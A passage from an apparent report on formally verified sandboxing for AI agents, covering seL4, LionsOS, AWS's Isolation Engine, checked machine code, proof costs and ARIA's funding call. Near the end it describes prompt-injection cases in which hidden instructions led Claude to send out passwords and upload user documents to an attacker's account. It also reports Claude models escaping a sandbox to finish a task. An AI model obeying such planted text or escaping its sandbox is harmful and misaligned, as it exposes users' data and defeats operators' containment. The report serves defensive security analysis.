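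| Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The kernel of the user's computer |
| gVisor | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses |
| Firecracker | Firecracker, KVM and the Linux kernel around it |
| Cowork's virtual machine | Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor and the system it belongs to |

Linux and KVM together have more than 2 million lines of code and are still growing. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Linux scheduler alone grew from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to more than 30,000 in version 6.12, released in 2024. That is a net gain of roughly 1,400 lines a year, or about a sixth of the size of seL4. The real-time version of seL4 increased that kernel's code by a similar share, and its proof took years to finish.

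The code that agent companies write around these mechanisms changes too. Anthropic moved the main program of Cowork's agent out of the virtual machine because any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. It also moved out some connectors to other software, replaced part of the network filter, and changed what Claude Code does at start-up. It reports no such changes to the hypervisors or gVisor, so a proof of the isolation mechanism alone would still have been valid after all these changes.

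### A verified component under ordinary virtual machines

AWS already has a partly verified component of this kind, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with about 330,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs. An agent that runs its commands in their own virtual machine on AWS's Graviton5 servers runs on top of the engine, with no change to the agent's software. The virtual machine runs ordinary Linux, which can change every day without affecting the proof. AWS has to update the proof only when the engine, its specification, the processor or the proof tools change.

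But if a company rents one virtual machine and runs fifty agents inside it in fifty containers, the engine treats all fifty as one tenant. The Linux kernel inside the virtual machine has to keep the agents apart, and nobody has verified that kernel. To get verified separation between its own agents, the company would have to rent a virtual machine for each agent or run another verified hypervisor inside the one it has. Firecracker isn't known to fill this gap. Wilson says AWS took the same security-first approach to it, but doesn't say AWS has proved it correct.

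### A verified microkernel with services above it

seL4 already has a kernel proof, but it lacks most of an operating system. Programs outside the kernel have to manage even the kernel's own memory. Heiser and colleagues call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" and say that several projects that tried to build on it appear to have been abandoned within a few years.

LionsOS, which the same group at UNSW is building, adds the missing parts as small components that each do one job in their own address space. A network card's driver only translates between the card and a standard set of queues. It passes pointers to packets but never has the packets in its address space. A second component shares the card among several programs, and a third copies each incoming packet to its recipient if the programs must not see one another's traffic.

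This keeps the parts small. The LionsOS drivers for three Ethernet cards are 397 to 668 lines long, while the Linux drivers for the same cards are 3,019 to 10,678. A second-year undergraduate wrote the first of the LionsOS drivers less than 18 months after writing her first program. In a payment terminal built on LionsOS, isolation depends on about 3,100 lines of code above the kernel. Another 66,000 lines, including the code for network protocols, run as libraries inside the programs that use them, and these lines cannot break isolation.

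Nobody has proved those 3,100 lines correct. The LionsOS team designed the components to be verifiable later, but left the proofs out of scope for now. The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every state of a simplified model, to show that the components' signals to one another cannot deadlock. At the rate of seL4's refinement proofs (11 py for 7,500 lines of C), proving the 3,100 lines would take about 4.5 py. This is an extrapolation, and small modules with separate proofs might take less.

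LionsOS is currently a poor fit for cloud servers. Heiser and colleagues built it for embedded systems such as cars and aircraft, where the designer knows the components in advance, and they do not yet aim to support cloud servers, smartphones or laptops. An agent service, by contrast, starts and stops sandboxes all day. LionsOS allows for programs that are unknown when the system is built, so a provider could perhaps set up a fixed number of slots on each server and load a new guest whenever a slot became free. But agents use shells, compilers and package managers written for Linux, so each slot would need a Linux virtual machine. The result would be much like AWS's design, except that the drivers and network components could also have proofs.

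The speed of LionsOS suggests that splitting a system into many isolated parts need not make it slow. In a test on one core of a small Arm board, LionsOS and Linux each sent back every network packet they received. Linux peaked at 500 megabits per second, using the whole core. LionsOS reached the network card's full gigabit per second with about a third of the core idle. The developers of LionsOS ran the test themselves, and it used native LionsOS components, not programs in a Linux virtual machine.

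### Checking machine code before it runs

Software fault isolation separates programs without relying on page tables. Several sandboxed programs share one address space, and a checker rejects any program whose machine code could reach outside its own region. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) verified the Arm checker used by a system called Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI).

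Each LFI sandbox is a 4 GiB region whose start address is a multiple of 2^32. The register x21 always holds that address, and the checker rejects any program with an instruction that writes to it. With a few exceptions, programs may load and store data only through a second register, x18. The only instruction that may write to x18 computes

x18 = x21 + (n mod 2^32),

where n is the value in any other register. Whatever n is, the result lies inside the region. If a program calculates a bad address, it ends up reading the wrong part of its own memory.

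The real rules are more complicated. A load at the last byte of the region would read past its end, and the stack pointer can move slightly outside the region. LFI therefore leaves 4 GiB unmapped on each side, so that any access there stops the program. The proof uses an invariant that puts limits on x18, x21, the stack pointer, the program counter and one other register. The theorem is that

if the invariant holds and the next instruction is one that the checker accepts, then no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or the invariant still holds.

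The checker evaluates each instruction separately, so the proof can too. Arm instructions are 32 bits long, and Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all 2^32 possible instructions. For each one it accepted, they had a solver test the theorem using Arm's formal description of the processor. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. People had to write only the invariant, about 20 lines, whereas stating and proving seL4's invariants took about 6.4 person-years. If the list of accepted instructions changes, someone has to run the check again, which takes about 3,200 core-hours per layout, or $160 at an assumed five cents per core-hour.

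The theorem covers much less than seL4's. It does not cover files or the network, which a sandboxed program reaches through LFI's runtime. The runtime is trusted code, and nobody has verified it or the operating system beneath it. Sotoudeh and Yedidia mention an existing verified runtime for WebAssembly, another sandboxing format, so it may be possible to close this gap. They removed the part of Arm's description that deals with atomic instructions, because it crashed their tools and the theorem does not concern races.

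Agents would also have to use software built with a special compiler. An agent can compile its own programs this way, and nobody has to trust the compiler, because the checker examines its output. But the checker would reject nearly every precompiled program that the agent downloads. The method, which relies on trying every case, does not carry over to x86 processors, because LFI uses sequences of instructions there and the number of combinations is too large.

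| Approach | What people prove | What they still trust | When they must prove again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation component under virtual machines | The component's code and the separation it enforces | Hardware, compiler and calls not yet covered | The component or processor changes |
| Microkernel with verified services | The kernel, then each driver and service | Hardware and any unverified service | The kernel, a service or the processor changes |
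| Checked machine code | That every accepted instruction stays in its region | LFI's runtime, the operating system, Arm's description of its processors | The list of instructions or the invariant changes |

### Sharing the cost across a fleet

A proof costs the same however many computers run the code. The cost for each of them is

cost per host per year = (first proof ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ number of hosts.

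If the first proof took all 31 person-years in the 2014 seL4 table and a person-year costs $250,000, the proof cost $7.75 million. If it stays in use for ten years and five people maintain it, that is $775,000 a year for the proof and $1.25 million a year for upkeep. The total is about $2 million a year, or $20 a year per host for 100,000 hosts and $2,000 for 1,000.

Only the 31 person-years come from a published source. The assumed salary cost is well above the $139,000 that the 2014 seL4 figures imply. Ten years is a cautious assumption, because the seL4 proof has been in use since 2009. The size of the upkeep team is the weakest assumption. Changes to seL4 took at least about 0.6 person-years a year between 2009 and 2014, counting only those with published figures. A cloud company that adds features every few months might need far more people.

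| Upkeep team | Total per year | Per host, 1,000 hosts | Per host, 100,000 hosts | Per host, 1 million hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.78 million | $775 | $7.75 | $0.78 |
| 2 people | $1.28 million | $1,275 | $12.75 | $1.28 |
| 5 people | $2.03 million | $2,025 | $20.25 | $2.03 |
| 20 people | $5.78 million | $5,775 | $57.75 | $5.78 |

We also assume that a server costs $10,000 a year to own and run. A proof maintained by five people then adds 20% to that cost for an operator with 1,000 servers, 1% for one with about 20,000, and 0.2% for one with 100,000.

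AI lowers the cost per host only modestly if it just makes the first proof cheaper. The fuller estimate for the xv6 proof in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* was 0.56 person-years plus $104,000 for tokens, or about $244,000 at the salary assumed here. With a first proof at that price, the cost per host for an operator with 100,000 hosts falls only from $20 to $13, because upkeep still takes five people. If agents also cut the upkeep team to one person, the cost per host falls to under $3 with 100,000 hosts and about $270 with 1,000. Cheaper re-proving therefore matters most to small operators.

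The formula leaves out any slowdown. If a verified system made a $10,000 server 1% slower, the loss would be about $100 a year, five times the $20 for the proof. That loss per server wouldn't shrink as the fleet grew, so for a large provider even a small slowdown could cost more than the whole verification budget. Published measurements don't show how large the loss would be. SeKVM's slowdown was under 10% in most application benchmarks, but part of that comes from virtualization itself.

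### The case for a verified default

Amazon's deployment is the best evidence that a verified default is possible. Its Graviton5 customers didn't have to ask for the Isolation Engine, port their software or hire Isabelle experts. A start-up that runs ten agents there shares the cost of the proof with every other customer. Saidi says AWS will extend the proof to all major components of the engine that affect security and maintain it as the engine gains features. If AWS does this for several years, it will show that a company can keep the proof of a commercial product up to date as the product changes.

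Agents could take on much of the re-proving. The median update to the xv6 proof took 35 minutes of agent time. Donaldson suggests that agents could also watch for solver-based proofs that break after unrelated edits, then adjust solver settings, hints and invariants until the proofs succeed again. He has no measurements of this.

Unverified kernels may also be getting easier to attack. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. An agent in an ordinary container is in much the same position as that user. Anthropic also says that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish an assigned task. If models keep improving at finding kernel bugs, patching them one at a time will become a weaker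 defence, and a proof that rules out whole classes of bugs will be worth more.

ARIA is spending £20 million to find out whether AI makes such proofs practical. It expects to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people, with £2.5–3.5 million each. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and proves a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and everyone reviews the results in the last. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over about seven cycles that would be at most £1.4 million, around half of a typical grant, so ARIA evidently doesn't expect AI-written proofs to be nearly free. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, which would let other organisations share the cost.

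One of these projects, Keystone, at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. Donaldson, who works on it, points out that businesses, governments and the public now routinely depend on language models, and that a failure to keep apart customers whose requests share a GPU could be very serious. He argues that serving software suits verification because it has an unusually clear specification. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes each next token as a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Fast implementations reuse earlier calculations and process many customers' requests together, and the team wants to prove that they still compute the same function. Keystone began only recently and has no results yet. It would protect the system where the model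 runs, but not the one where the agent's commands run.

ARIA's call also describes a project closer to agent sandboxes, as an example for applicants rather than a project it has funded. Each agent would run in its own compartment and could use only the tools, files and network addresses for which it holds capabilities, as in seL4. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent. ARIA considers seL4 a strong base and says the main missing piece is a small verified broker above it that would handle the agent's requests.

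### Obstacles that more money could reduce

Device drivers take a lot of work because there are so many of them. LionsOS can support devices without verifying every driver by running a Linux driver inside its own small virtual machine, connected to the rest of the system through the standard queues. According to the LionsOS team, this takes a few weeks for each class of device, and a disk driver and its Linux kernel need only 12 MiB of memory. The driver can still misuse any data that passes through it, and each request takes longer, so a server's fastest network and storage devices would probably need native drivers.

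Frequent feature changes are also mainly a cost. A company could hire more people to redo the proofs, or keep new features outside the verified part, as AWS does by leaving scheduling and memory allocation to the unverified Nitro Hypervisor. But hiring is harder than the formula implies, because few people can do this work and training more takes years. Donaldson found that AI helped him learn the proof assistant Lean quickly, but he thinks it will probably lead to fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be useful. In the xv6 project, experts found the right concepts when the agents were stuck.

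The unproved parts of a verified system should shrink as teams do more proofs, but calling the system "verified" can obscure how much remains. AWS's proof still left out PCI devices in 2026. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that seL4 leaves complex parts such as memory management outside the kernel and its proof. A mistake there can do serious damage, because the program that manages memory decides which programs get it.

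Nobody is close to verifying a kernel that does everything Linux does, but for compatibility an agent can run unverified Linux inside a virtual machine, as long as the layer underneath is sound. Every agent then needs the memory and start-up time of a second kernel. This overhead matters on a service that opens a new sandbox for each short task, and it is one reason providers use containers.

### Obstacles that money would not remove

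Some obstacles lie in the hardware. ARIA notes that processor makers usually describe their instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations disagree. GPUs are a harder case because much of the relevant behaviour is known only to their makers. LionsOS can reuse a Linux GPU driver, but only to draw on a screen, not to run a language model. At least one AI accelerator is getting a formal description. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes this work on Amazon's Trainium chip and gives a fully verified compiler as a long-term goal. Outsiders can't do the same for a chip whose maker won't disclose how it works, however much they spend.

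This affects agents less than it affects the models behind them. Editing files, searching the web and running tests rarely need a GPU, so a provider could run those tasks under verified isolation while the model runs on unverified servers. An agent that trains models or processes video would need a GPU in its sandbox.

Timing leaks are another hardware problem. Two virtual machines on one processor share caches, so one may learn something about the other by timing its own memory accesses. The seL4 and SeKVM proofs don't rule this out, and ARIA excludes physical side channels from its definition of the problem. A provider can reduce the risk by giving each customer separate processor cores or whole machines, but then it pays for idle hardware, and no proof of today's kernels would remove the need for this separation.

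A proof also can't prevent failures elsewhere in the product, which is where Anthropic has found its own so far. It says the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that limits which system calls a program can make) have been dependable. Claude Code read a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the project, so attackers could hide commands in the file. In an internal test, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste instructions telling Claude to send away a file of passwords, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

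Cowork's network filter had a different fault. It allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Instructions hidden in a file told Claude to upload the user's documents there, using an attacker's account. The filter did what its developers intended, so a proof of its code would have succeeded. The mistake was in the specification, which listed approved destinations but did not restrict whose account the data went to. A verified kernel does not limit how an agent uses access it has been given.

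This is one company's account of the failures it knows about, so it is weak evidence that gVisor and commercial hypervisors have no serious flaws. It does suggest that today a verified filter with a better specification might prevent more harm than a verified kernel. That would change if attackers or agents began to break out through the kernel regularly, and the Linux flaws that Mythos Preview found make such escapes more likely.

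Finally, many agents run on computers whose kernel the agent's developer cannot choose. Claude Code uses whatever kernel its user has, and on a Mac or a Windows PC, only Apple or Microsoft could make verified isolation the default. Some customers also dislike strong isolation. Security staff at companies considering Cowork asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them collect the logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as watching live.
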